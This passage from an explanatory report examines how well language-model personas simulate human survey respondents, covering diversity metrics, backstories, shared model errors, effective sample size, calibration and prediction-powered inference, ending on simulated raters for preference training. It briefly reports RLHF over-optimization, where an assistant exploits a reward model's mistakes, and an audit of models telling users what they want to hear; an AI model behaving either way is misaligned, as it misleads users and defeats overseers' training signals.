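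d = (1/S) × Σ_s |ΔE_internal(s) − ΔE_population| / √2

where S is the number of people, ΔE_internal(s) is the distance between person s's two colors as the eye perceives it, and ΔE_population is the average distance between colors picked by different people. Over 199 words, the human average was 15.82.

Murthy and colleagues then had language models with 7 billion parameters play 150 subjects each and name two colors per word. The models came in pairs, and one model in each pair had gone through alignment training, the part of post-training that teaches a model which of several responses people or other models prefer. Two of the non-aligned models gave too many invalid answers, which left three complete pairs.

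No model came near the human score, and alignment training lowered the score by 0.495 on average. If that figure is in the score's own units, the drop is small compared with the gap between models and people. Alignment training would then explain only a little of the missing variety, since the non-aligned models lacked it too. Most of those models had already been trained to follow instructions.

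Noise alone can also produce a high score. Suppose every subject picks red or blue twice by tossing a coin, and the two colors are 60 units apart. Half the subjects pick the same color twice (a distance of 0) and half pick both (a distance of 60), while picks by different subjects are 30 apart on average. Both 0 and 60 differ from that average by 30, so the score is 30 / √2, or about 21, which is higher than the human average even though all the subjects choose in the same way.

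In the temperature runs, all 150 subjects had the same prompt, so any rise in the score at higher temperatures came from run-to-run noise. Changing the prompt raised the score more than changing the temperature did (coefficients of 0.294 and 0.093). But the controls, which were unrelated passages and scrambled text, added more variety than demographic personas. Each subject kept the same passage for both picks, so the passage could create lasting differences between subjects. Because scrambled text doesn't describe a person, those differences would not reflect differences between people.

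In the second task, people and models judged which of two things is more similar to a third, such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Murthy and colleagues used a clustering method to estimate the probability that a group holds more than one concept of each thing. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Alignment training lowered it by 0.079 in the models, and a few non-aligned models reached the human level. But the models generally showed no more variety about politicians than about animals, even though people agree less about politicians.

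### Backstories for base models

A more radical remedy is to use a base model, which has had no post-training. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), the studies that report persona collapse tested mainly or only post-trained models.

Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) combined base models with long life stories in *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*. They prompted a language model with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 first-person answers. In one, a narrator in their 60s remembers going to school hungry while their mother spent grocery money on roses. The stories often leave out facts that a survey needs, so the researchers asked the model to answer as each narrator and give their age, education and other details. They asked several times because the same backstory could produce different answers. Even these long stories therefore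 left some run-to-run variance in basic facts such as age, which a real person would report consistently between interviews.

They then matched the backstories to real respondents in three Pew surveys. The match between person i and backstory j is

w(i, j) = Π_l P(d_jl = t_il)

where t_il is the person's answer to demographic question l, and P is how often the model gives that answer with backstory j. If a narrator is 50 to 64 years old in 80 percent of calls and a woman in 90 percent, the match with a 55-year-old woman is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In the simpler version, called greedy matching, each person gets the best-matching backstory, even if someone else already has it. The prompt then contained the backstory and the person's real demographic facts.

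The table gives the average Wasserstein distance between simulated and human answers, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other.

| Model and persona | 2016 survey (Wave 34) | 2021 survey (Wave 92) | 2021 survey (Wave 99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B, short biography | 0.254 | 0.348 | 0.296 |
| Llama-3-70B, demographic questions and answers | 0.238 | 0.371 | 0.327 |
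| Llama-3-70B, greedily matched backstory | 0.227 | 0.313 | 0.288 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, short biography | 0.260 | 0.359 | 0.237 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, demographic questions and answers | 0.347 | 0.429 | 0.395 |
| Mixtral-8x22B, greedily matched backstory | 0.247 | 0.392 | 0.320 |
| Two random halves of the human sample | 0.057 | 0.091 | 0.081 |

With Llama, backstories beat the better of the two older prompts in all three surveys, but they closed only 4 to 14 percent of the remaining gap to the human figure. With Mixtral, they did worse than a short biography in two of the three. Moon and colleagues highlight improvements of up to 18 percent in the distance and 27 percent in consistency, but those figures compare greedy matching with randomly assigned backstories, not with older kinds of persona.

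Backstories also raised Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, in the 2016 survey from 0.68 with the better of the older prompts to 0.71, compared with 0.78 among people. But the model had all its earlier answers in context, which could account for part of that consistency. The study did not retest the simulated respondents on the survey questions or compare them with the individual people they were matched to.

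### Models as mixtures of voices

Minwoo Kang, one of Moon's coauthors, makes the broader case for base models in a Berkeley dissertation, *User Simulation via Language Models* (2026). Kang argues that many reported failures of simulated people are failures of assistant models. In Kang's view, a chatbot asked to play a user produces an assistant's idea of a user and loses the base model's mixture of speakers.

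Kang compared seven base models with their post-trained versions on five collections of conversations, having each model write a person's next message. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each token, and a perplexity of 10 is equivalent to choosing among 10 equally likely tokens. If a model has learned how people write, its perplexity should be about the same on human messages as on its own. The next table shows perplexity on Reddit conversations for two of the pairs, which this report converted from Kang's figures.

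| Model | Its own messages | Human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, base | 17 | 11 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, instruction-tuned | 10 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B, base | 21 | 13 |
| Qwen3-14B, post-trained | 3 | 86 |

Post-trained Qwen assigns high probability to the messages it writes and very low probability to messages from real people. The base models don't match people exactly either, since their messages are less predictable than human ones.

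Kang also used MAUVE, a score that reaches 1 when two collections of text are statistically indistinguishable. Base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 on three of the collections, and post-trained models scored substantially lower. This is strong evidence about the overall variety of messages, but MAUVE compares whole collections, so swapping messages among the simulated speakers would not change the score.

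Base models are also harder to use. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), models judged short descriptions of people. The base models gave far more invalid answers than the instruction-tuned ones, and their valid answers were less stable, but the instruction-tuned models' answers varied less than people's. The better choice may depend on the question. *SimBench* (2025) reports that base models tend to be more accurate on questions where people disagree, and instruction-tuned models on questions where people agree.

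To deal with the unusable answers, Kang has the base model write several candidate messages and an instruction-tuned model pick one without rewriting it. This tandem's MAUVE scores were nearly the same as the base models'. The method could be riskier for survey questions with a few fixed options. Suppose a base model answers "yes" 70 percent of the time and "no" 30 percent, and the second model picks "yes" whenever it appears among eight candidates. The tandem would then answer "no" only if all eight candidates were "no", which happens less than once in 10,000 times. To avoid this, the second model would have to reject only unusable answers and choose among the rest at random.

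### When the model writes the personas

A model wrote Moon and colleagues' backstories. Companies and researchers also often have an instruction-tuned model invent personas, because census tables contain few facts about each person and no opinions. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, used about a million personas and six open models to test the expectation that more detail makes personas more varied.

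The study started with 1,000 personas per US state, whose age, sex, race and other basic facts followed census data. A model then added details in three ways, each giving it more freedom than the last. It chose further facts, such as education and occupation, from fixed lists; added political views and leisure interests in its own words; or wrote an entire free-form description.

The more detail the model wrote into the personas, the further left the simulated elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 shifted. When Llama 3.1 70B wrote free-form descriptions and then voted as those personas, Democrats won every state in the simulated 2024 election. The plain census personas came closest to the real result. The richer descriptions therefore made the votes more uniform as well as shifting their average.

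Li and colleagues also had each model answer as personas that the other models had written. The pattern persisted, so it doesn't depend on a model playing its own characters. A likely cause is the tone of the descriptions, which became more positive as they grew longer, with many words such as "proud" and "community" and few signs of hardship. The hungry child in Moon and colleagues' example would be out of place among them. Neither study compared the two kinds of story directly, so it is unclear whether the base model explains that difference.

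The bias also appeared in questions outside politics. Personas with more model-written detail more often preferred an expensive, environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, a liberal arts degree to a technical one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so the results show that the personas' answers shifted but not how far they were from real people's.

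A newer model may not help. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) compared six models on eight issues, using 640 personas. Across the models, the average error in the share choosing each side ranged from 23 to 31 percentage points. GPT-6-sol did no better than the much older GPT-4.1-mini, with errors of 31 and 30 points. Reweighting the personas to resemble the survey's mix of people reduced the average error within groups only from 25.0 to 24.2 points.

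### Covering every view or matching how common it is

A varied population can mean one that includes every view or one that matches how common each view is. Suppose 90 percent of people support a policy, 8 percent are undecided and 2 percent strongly oppose it. A sample with equal numbers of each group includes every view, which is useful for finding out what would anger the opponents. If it were used as a poll, strong opposition would appear to be 33 percent instead of 2 percent. A random sample of 100 people has the right frequencies on average, but it would include only about two opponents. About 13 percent of such samples would include none.

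Paglieri, Cross and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Persona Generators*, searched for programs that write varied personas on any subject, aiming to cover the range of possible answers. Each program first sets its personas' positions on the dimensions a questionnaire measures, then expands those positions into full descriptions. Gemma 3 27B, an open model, answers the questionnaire as each persona. Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrites the program, and the search keeps versions whose personas give more widely spread answers.

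After 500 rounds, the best program covered 82 percent of the possible range of answers on ten new questionnaires. Nemotron Personas, a ready-made set based on US demographic statistics, covered 73 percent. Paglieri and colleagues also compared 100 personas of each kind with 1,000 real people on a Big Five personality test.

| Source of personas | Personas within the human range | Human range covered | Difference from human frequencies (KL divergence) |
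|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved program | 98.0% | 62.9% | 0.99 |
| Program that Claude Opus 4.6 designed for diversity | 100.0% | 54.1% | 2.16 |
| Nemotron Personas | 100.0% | 51.5% | 3.00 |
| Invented childhood memories | 100.0% | 44.0% | 3.73 |
| A name only | 100.0% | 28.1% | 5.03 |

The KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical. Aiming for coverage therefore also brought the frequencies closer to human ones, which Paglieri and colleagues take as evidence that coverage and matching human frequencies don't conflict. They don't conflict as long as the starting population is too narrow, because any widening then helps with both. Once a population covers the human range, adding more people with rare views would make the frequencies worse.

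The evolved program had some advantages in this comparison. It receives the dimensions that the questionnaire measures, and the personality test was one of the examples Gemini followed when it wrote the training questionnaires. But the search did not use the human answers. The personas also differed outside questionnaires. When a distracted driver damaged their car, some of the evolved personas lost their temper, while those from the other sources stayed polite and cooperative.

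The method increases the spread between personas. The personas are invented, so there is no real individual to compare each one with. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that a researcher whose personas cover every view can resample them to match any target population. But this requires knowing how common each view is in that population, and for a new question that information can only come from human data.

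Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, learn the frequencies from human data instead. Their method sorts real texts, such as film reviews, into clusters and has a language model summarize each cluster as a persona. To write a new review, it draws a persona and a real example at random and puts both in the prompt:

p(y | x) = Σ_k π_k Σ_j Ω_kj p_LM(y | g_k, x_j, y_j, x)

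Here x is the task, y is the new text, g_k is persona k, and x_j and y_j are the task and text of example j. The weight π_k is the probability of drawing persona k, and Ω_kj is the probability of then drawing example j. A small network chooses both probabilities to make the real texts as probable as possible, without changing the language model.

Suppose persona A says "yes" to a question 90 percent of the time and persona B 20 percent, while 41 percent of the public says "yes". Drawing A 30 percent of the time and B 70 percent matches the public, since 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41. But if only 10 percent of the public said "yes", no weights would work, because any mix of the two personas says "yes" at least 20 percent of the time.

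On news articles and on film and restaurant reviews, the method lowered one measure of distance from human text by 58 percent on average compared with the best alternative, and raised MAUVE by 28 percent. A sentiment classifier trained on its film reviews scored 0.865 on real IMDB reviews, compared with 0.877 for one trained on real reviews. Bui and colleagues did not test survey answers. Their method also draws a new persona and example for every text, so no simulated individual persists from one text to the next.

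More variety can also make a simulation less accurate. *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys* (2025) tested a prompting method, ClaimSim, that made predictions more diverse. With GPT-4o-mini, ClaimSim reduced the distance from human answers on gender from 0.56 to 0.47 and on religion from 0.70 to 0.47, but raised it on politics from 0.63 to 0.96.

Fine-tuning on human answers can have similarly mixed results. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), it raised the average variance from 0.06 to 0.09, close to the human 0.10, but the distribution of answers still differed detectably from the human one on at least 21 of 22 questions. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), a fine-tuned model's answers did not vary at all on one question that divided real people.

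### Would several models make a better population?

If one model's answers vary too little, a researcher could divide the personas among models from different companies. How much variation this adds depends on how different the models are.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warn in *Artificial Hivemind* that combining models may not give true diversity. They gave more than 70 models open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and measured how similar the responses' embeddings were. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a response's meaning, and a similarity of 1 means that two embeddings point in the same direction. When one model answered the same request 50 times, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases. Responses from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto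 for a self-help page.

Those scores are hard to interpret without knowing how similar two different answers to the same request normally are. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data and found that responses expressing different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The lower end of the range for different models is therefore about what responses with different ideas would score. Still, in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 percent of same-model pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 20 to 32 percent of pairs with different ideas, so some excess similarity remains.

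Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. Without it, they can't say whether models are less varied than people, who have compared time to a river since antiquity. They did find that adding models did not add much variety to the metaphors for time. The river appeared in 80.5 percent of 750 responses from 15 recent models, and in 90.2 percent of responses from 43 models in the original study.

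They also split the total variety in the pooled responses into variety within each model and variety between the models' averages. Asking for a metaphor as a poet with startling imagery raised the number of directions of variation in the pooled embeddings from 44 to 120, but the number between the models' averages rose only from 6.5 to 8.1. The effective number of distinct ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, so much of the gain may be in the wording.

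Models resemble one another in their mistakes as well. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent expected by chance. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, which suggests that better models may not be more diverse.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts of 568 events by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If m forecasters are equally accurate and their errors correlate at ρ, averaging their forecasts leaves ρ + (1 − ρ)/m of one forecaster's error variance. That is 85 percent for three models with a correlation of 0.77, compared with 47 percent for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

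In surveys too, Suchecki and Florès's two models mostly erred in the same direction, so mixing them would leave most of those errors in place.

When models disagree, mixing them can make a simulated population look better than it is. On general trust in other people, Gemini's average was 0.56 human standard deviations too low and GPT-5-mini's was 0.49 too high. If each model answered for a random half of the personas, the combined average would be almost exactly right. The gap between the two models would also add variance equal to about 28 percent of the human variance, and in a histogram this might look like a difference between trusting and distrustful people.

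Splitting the personas between two companies' models would add differences between personas, and these would persist on a retest if each persona kept the same model. But whether a persona was trusting would then depend partly on which model answered for it, which has nothing to do with the real person the persona represents. In a crossed design, where both models answer for every persona, this variance would be attributed to the model rather than the persona. The differences among personas within each model would not change.

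## How many human respondents are a thousand simulated answers worth?

Drawing more answers from one model doesn't correct any of its errors, and adding other models still leaves the errors they all share. This limits how much anyone can trust the average of a simulated sample of any size.

The 95 percent confidence interval for a poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people extends about 0.06 standard deviations to either side of the poll's average. It is that narrow because people differ from the population average in different directions, and most of these differences cancel out. A level shift, the gap between the average simulated answer and the average human one, doesn't cancel out because it affects every answer the model gives.

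### Independent calls, shared errors

Fresh calls to a model don't influence each other, but Lin argues in *From Prompts to Constructs* (2027) that they are not independent in the way that people are. They share the same parameters and training history, so a researcher who treats them as separate participants overstates the effective sample size and gets confidence intervals that are too narrow. Tsai and Lai's check on their simulated consumers could not have revealed this problem, because an error that is the same in every rating doesn't make one rating predict the next.

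GPT-5-mini's answers about interest in politics show how misleading the usual interval can be. In Suchecki and Florès's data, these answers have only 0.13 times the variance of the human answers, and their average is 0.64 human standard deviations too high. With 1,000 simulated answers, the usual formula gives an interval of about 0.02 human standard deviations to either side of their average. That is roughly a third as wide as the interval from 1,000 people, and its center is nearly 30 times its half-width from the human average. The formula gives a good interval for the average answer GPT-5-mini would give over unlimited calls, but a pollster wants to know the human average.

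Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls this mistake pseudoreplication and compares it with an experiment in which one person reads 40 sentences. That experiment has 40 observations but only one participant. Lin also warns against using simulated answers to choose the sample size for a human study. If the simulated standard deviation is half the human one, the standard formula will give a sample only a quarter as large as the study needs.

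Statisticians have a correction for answers that come in groups. If N answers fall into groups of m, and answers in the same group have an intraclass correlation of ICC, they carry as much information as this many independent answers:

N_eff = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

*The Granularity Gap* (2026) audited whether Gemini models tell users what they want to hear. It collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt. Responses to the same prompt were correlated, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.171, so the full set was worth about 1,716 independent responses. The audit's original confidence intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow.

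The loss is greater for repeated calls with the same persona, because a persona usually gives similar answers each time. At GPT-5-mini's mean ICC of 0.825, ten calls to each of 100 personas are worth 1,000 / (1 + 9 × 0.825) ≈ 119 independent answers. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.997 over 30 calls, so it treats its 12 matched personas, not the calls, as its units.

Even when answers are grouped by persona, they all belong to one larger group because they come from the same model. Data from one model can't be used to estimate how much models differ. Lin recommends about 20 or more models for a stable estimate of that variation, and advises researchers who test fewer than five to describe those models without generalizing to others.

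### What more models, personas and calls can reduce

Suppose a researcher divides P personas evenly among K models and calls each persona R times. If model k answers for persona p, the answer on call r is

Y_kpr = μ + m_k + u_p + e_kpr

Here μ is the human average and m_k is model k's level shift. As before, u_p is the persona's stable difference and e_kpr is the run-to-run error. The average of all the answers contains the average of K level shifts, P persona differences and PR run-to-run errors. If these are independent and average zero in the long run, the expected squared error of the simulated average is

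σ_m² / K + σ_u² / P + σ_e² / (PR)

The formula leaves out interactions, such as one model exaggerating a persona more than another model does. It also assumes the personas are a random sample of the population. If every model answered for every persona, the last term would shrink to σ_e² / (KPR), but the other two would stay the same.

More calls per persona reduce only the last term, which is usually small already. On the item about disliking change in *Plausible but Not Valid*, the standard deviation averaged 0.55 points between personas and 0.21 points between repeated draws. With 30 personas, the last two terms add up to 0.0116 at one call each and 0.0102 at 20 calls each, a reduction of only 12 percent. Doubling the number of personas instead would halve that sum with only twice as many calls.

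With a single model, K is 1 and the first term is the square of that model's level shift. The table applies the formula to GPT-5-mini on a question with a shift of 0.50, the average size of the model's shift across Suchecki and Florès's 15 questions. It also uses the model's average stable variance between personas (0.52) and run-to-run variance (0.098), both in units of human variance.

| Personas | Calls each | Model term | Persona term | Run-to-run term | Typical error, in human standard deviations |
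|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.052 | 0.0098 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0052 | 0.0010 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.0001 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.00001 | 0.50 |

Going from 10 personas to 100 helps a little. Beyond that, the researcher pays for answers that hardly change the error.

### Converting a level shift into people

How many real people would give an equally accurate average? The following calculation is this report's own. The average of n randomly chosen people has an expected squared error of 1/n, measured in units of human variance. A very large simulated sample with a level shift of s human standard deviations has a squared error of s². The two are equal when

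n = 1 / s²

A shift of 0.50 is therefore worth 4 people. GPT-5-mini's shift of 0.14 on worry about climate change is worth about 51. Its shift of 1.06 on whether other people try to be fair is worth 0.9, so one randomly chosen person's answer would estimate the average slightly better than any number of answers from the model.

| Question | Gemini 2.5 Flash: shift | Worth in people | GPT-5-mini: shift | Worth in people |
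|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | −0.09 | 123 | +0.02 | 2,500 |
| Loyalty to leaders | −0.81 | 1.5 | −0.09 | 123 |
| Worry about climate change | +0.43 | 5 | +0.14 | 51 |
| Religiousness | −0.25 | 16 | −0.17 | 35 |
| Trust in other people | −0.56 | 3 | +0.49 | 4 |
| Interest in politics | +0.79 | 1.6 | +0.64 | 2.4 |
| Other people try to be fair | +0.17 | 35 | +1.06 | 0.9 |

The figures vary so widely between questions that giving a model a single number makes little sense. Gemini's answers are worth 35 human respondents on fairness and 1.5 on loyalty to leaders, while GPT-5-mini's are worth less than one on fairness and 123 on loyalty. A researcher who didn't already have the human answers couldn't tell on which question a model's answers were worth more.

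The estimate of 2,500 people for life satisfaction is also less reliable than it looks. A shift that rounds to 0.02 could be equivalent to about 1,600 to 4,400 people, and the human average has a standard error of about 0.01. With only 1,000 personas, the persona and run-to-run terms would add about 0.0006 to the squared error and lower the estimate to about 1,000 people.

The conversion assumes that the human survey is an unbiased, simple random sample of the right population, but real surveys fall short of this. If the people who agree to an interview differ from everyone else by 0.1 standard deviations, even an enormous survey is worth only 100 randomly chosen people by the same formula. The conversion also applies only to a single average, so it undervalues a model that predicts the effects of experiments, because a constant error cancels out when groups are compared.

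Adding more models would reduce the error only partly. If the shifts of Gemini and GPT-5-mini were independent, pooling the two would halve their average squared shift, from 0.29 to about 0.14. Across all 15 questions, the pooled figure is actually 0.22, because the two models usually err in the same direction. This implies that about 0.16 of the squared error is common to both models and 0.13 is specific to each. With K models of this kind, the squared error would be roughly 0.16 + 0.13 / K, so even an unlimited number of them would be worth only about six people. An estimate from two models is rough, but it shows why the term σ_m² / K is too small when models share errors.

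A larger training set wouldn't necessarily remove the shift either. In *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, Yang (2026) proves that, for a fixed class of models and under several assumptions, the squared error of a model's average approaches a squared "representation bias" as the training data grow. Yang still concludes that well-calibrated models could replace human experiments in many prediction tasks at lower cost. This follows only where the bias is small, and checking that requires human answers.

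### Choosing how many answers to simulate

Researchers often have human answers to earlier questions. Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use those answers to decide how many simulated answers to collect for a new question. They keep the simulated sample small on purpose, because a small sample gives a wide confidence interval, which leaves room for the model's error.

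In one illustration, 40 percent of people would answer yes to a question, but 60 percent of simulated respondents do. With six simulated answers or fewer, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is so narrow that it excludes 40 percent. A good sample size is somewhere in between.

For k simulated answers with average ȳ and standard deviation s, the basic interval is

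ȳ ± z × s × √(C / k)

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. The ordinary formula has C = 1. Huang and colleagues set C above 1, because an interval centered on a biased average can't reach its stated coverage at any sample size without some extra width. In their experiments C is 2.

The method then has four steps:

1. Take m earlier questions that people have answered, and simulate many answers to each.
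2. For every k, build an interval from the first k simulated answers to each question. Count the share of questions on which the human average lies outside the interval.
3. Choose the largest k at which this share, for k and every smaller sample size, is at most α/2. Here α is the acceptable rate of misses, or 5 percent for a 95 percent interval.
4. Simulate k answers to the new question and report the interval they give.

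The limit is α/2 instead of α because the human averages also come from samples. Suppose the true human average is 3.0 and the simulated interval runs from 3.1 to 3.5, which is a miss. The miss is visible if the human sample averages 2.9, but not if it averages 3.2, because 3.2 falls inside the interval. A sample average is about equally likely to be above or below the true one, so as few as half of the real misses could be visible.

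If the human samples are large, the interval for a new question includes the true human average with a probability of at least

1 − α − √(2 / m)

In one dataset, each test used 231 of the 385 opinion questions for calibration. The last term in the guarantee is then 0.09, so a 95 percent interval is guaranteed only about 86 percent coverage. The intervals did better than this in the tests, with miss rates close to or below the target. The guarantee holds however poor the model is, because a poor model gets a small k and a wide interval.

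Huang and colleagues interpret k/C as the number of people a model is worth. They compare the model to a call center with a fixed staff of real people, chosen at random from the population, where each call reaches one of them. If the staff numbers 50, a million calls will reveal the average opinion of those 50 people very precisely but nothing about anyone else.

This number has been estimated for eight models on two sets of questions, one from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans and the other from a mathematics platform used by students aged 11 to 14. On the opinion questions, GPT-4o did best, at about 58 people, followed by DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-5 mini, the newest of the eight, was not among the top three. On the mathematics questions, where the model had to predict how many students would answer correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. None of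 the eight is a leading model today, so these numbers may be out of date.

For GPT-4o, a value of 58 with C = 2 means collecting about 116 simulated answers to an opinion question. A thousand would be nearly nine times that number, and the resulting interval would miss the human average too often.

The 58 doesn't mean that GPT-4o is as informative as an ordinary poll of 58 people, because the experiments used a more cautious interval than the basic one. The cautious interval remains valid at very small sample sizes but is much wider. On the opinion scale, which runs from −1 to 1, one term of its formula adds about 0.36 in each direction when k is 116. The usual formula would give an interval of only 0.15 in each direction for 58 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.6. The 58 therefore also can't be compared with the 4 people that a shift of 0.50 is worth.

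### When the new question is different

The guarantee assumes that the new question and the calibration questions are random draws from the same collection. If they aren't, the error measured on the calibration questions may differ from the error on the new one.

Suppose a researcher calibrates GPT-5-mini on questions about life satisfaction, religion, climate worry and loyalty to leaders. The model's shift is at most 0.17 on each, so the method would let the researcher use many simulated answers and report a narrow interval. The researcher then asks the model whether other people try to be fair, a question where the shift is 1.06. The interval would miss the true value by a wide margin, and the researcher could not tell this from the simulated answers.

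Huang and colleagues' two datasets imply a similar failure, because a sample size that suits GPT-4o on opinion questions would be too large for school mathematics, where its answers are less accurate. Their opinion questions were also more alike than those in most questionnaires. All had five options in a natural order, and the researchers kept the 400 with the most typical wording, as measured by embeddings, before removing 15 faulty ones. A question about a product that didn't exist when people answered the earlier questions would differ from those questions much more than these differed from one another.

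Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average across all questions, not to each kind of question. Suppose 90 percent of a question bank concerns politics and 10 percent concerns trust. If the intervals contain the true value 99 percent of the time on politics but only 59 percent of the time on trust, overall coverage is still 95 percent, which would mislead someone who cares only about trust. The calibration also applies only to one model and one way of prompting it, so a researcher who changes either has to calibrate again.

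### Correcting the model with a small human sample

If researchers ask some people the new question, they don't have to assume that it resembles earlier ones. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, combines a small human sample with many predictions. Sociologists also know it as the mixed subjects design, a name from a 2025 paper by David Broska, Michael Howes and Austin van Loon. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, trace the logic to the difference estimator, a much older technique in survey statistics.

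The researcher needs n people who have answered the question, and a much larger file of N people from the same population who haven't. The model predicts an answer for everyone in both groups from facts such as age and education. If Y_i is a person's real answer and f(X_i) is the prediction for someone with characteristics X_i, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ f(X_j) + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f(X_i))

The first term is the average prediction in the large file. The second is the average error of the predictions among the people who answered, which corrects the first.

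Suppose a researcher asks 200 people how much they trust others, from 0 to 10, and has a census file on 10,000 other people. A language model predicts everyone's answers, and its predictions average 6.2 for the census file and 6.3 for the 200 people. The 200 people's real answers average 5.1, so the predictions for them are 1.2 points too high on average. Subtracting that error from the census file's predicted average gives a population estimate of 6.2 − 1.2 = 5.0. This is slightly below the survey's 5.1 because, judging by the predictions, the 200 people are a little more trusting than the population.

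The model's level shift makes no difference to the estimate. If every prediction were three points higher, both terms would change by three points in opposite directions. What matters is whether the predictions can tell people apart. When the large file is big enough for its own sampling error to be negligible, the variance of the estimate is

Var(Y − f(X)) / n

compared with Var(Y) / n for the survey alone. If the predictions explain a share R² of the variance in people's answers and are on the right scale, the remaining variance is (1 − R²) × Var(Y). The survey is then as precise as one with

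n / (1 − R²)

respondents. An R² of 0.10 makes 200 interviews worth 222, an R² of 0.20 makes them worth 250, and an R² of 0.40 makes them worth 333. The R² values of 1.8 to 10.8 percent that Ahn and colleagues found for simulated individuals would add only about 2 to 12 percent.

Wei and Zhu measured the gain for 83 outcomes from the General Social Survey and the National Health Interview Survey, using the Census Bureau's American Community Survey as the large file. Statistical models trained on survey answers increased the effective sample size for estimates of averages by about 7 to 12 percent. A survey would therefore need about 890 to 935 interviews to match 1,000 ordinary ones. Language models produced smaller gains. Gains were generally larger for health than for opinions, and larger for averages than for regression coefficients, such as the relation between education and an opinion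 after adjusting for age.

Predictions on the wrong scale can make the estimate worse than the survey alone. Suchecki and Florès's data show how, although they did not use the method themselves. Gemini's answers correlate at 0.28 with those of the real people behind the personas, and they have 0.872 times the human variance. Subtracting them from the real answers leaves a variance of

1 + 0.872 − 2 × 0.28 × √0.872 = 1.35

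in human units, which is more than the 1 it started with. A thousand interviews would then be worth about 740. The simulated personas differ from one another by so much, and often in the wrong way, that subtracting their answers adds noise. For GPT-5-mini, the figure is about 830.

Multiplying the predictions by a weight solves this problem, and an extension called PPI++ estimates a suitable weight from the data. The best weight for these two models is about 0.3, so the researcher would keep less than a third of each difference the model predicts. A thousand interviews would then be worth about 1,085 when combined with Gemini's predictions and 1,070 with GPT-5-mini's. Both figures are approximations based on averages over 15 questions. They also assume a large file containing all 31 persona attributes, but a census doesn't record attributes such as how much people value following rules.

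The human sample still has to represent the population. Survey weights, which Wei and Zhu build into the estimator, can adjust for an uneven sample, but the survey and the large file must describe the same population and measure the same facts in the same way. The correction for a subgroup also depends on how many of its members took part, which for people over 75 might be only 20 of the 200.

When a survey has many questions, researchers must also decide how to divide a limited number of interviews among them. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) addresses this problem when no one has yet answered the new questions. The variance formula generally suggests asking more people the questions on which the prediction errors vary most.

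More simulated answers can't replace those interviews. In the trust example, suppose people's answers have a standard deviation of 2 and R² is 0.10. The standard error is 0.141 with the survey alone and 0.134 with either 10,000 or a million predictions added. Lowering it to 0.1 would take 400 interviews without the predictions, or about 360 with them.

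## When can simulated stakeholders be used in alignment work?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act on the values and intentions of the people they should answer to. These people, a system's stakeholders, include its users and others it affects. Asking them is slow and expensive, so developers now use simulated respondents to rate an assistant's replies during training, try out a finished assistant, or judge the rules it should follow. These uses depend on different kinds of variation, so a simulation that is good enough for one can fail badly at another.

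### Raters for preference training

Assistants learn much of their behavior from comparisons. A rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Developers train a reward model to predict these picks, then train the assistant to write replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the training goes too far, the assistant learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, and its scores keep rising while people like its replies less. Researchers call this over-optimization.

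*AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) simulates this process for researchers who can't afford human raters. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with human raters 65 percent of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another (66 percent). But its picks were too consistent. Assistants trained on them kept improving no matter how heavily they were optimized, which didn't happen when the picks came from human raters.

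Dubois and colleagues therefore added variation in two ways. They replaced the single prompt with 13 simulated raters, using three OpenAI models and different prompts and examples. One rater was instructed to prefer long replies and another to prefer short ones. The team then reversed a random quarter of the choices used for training.

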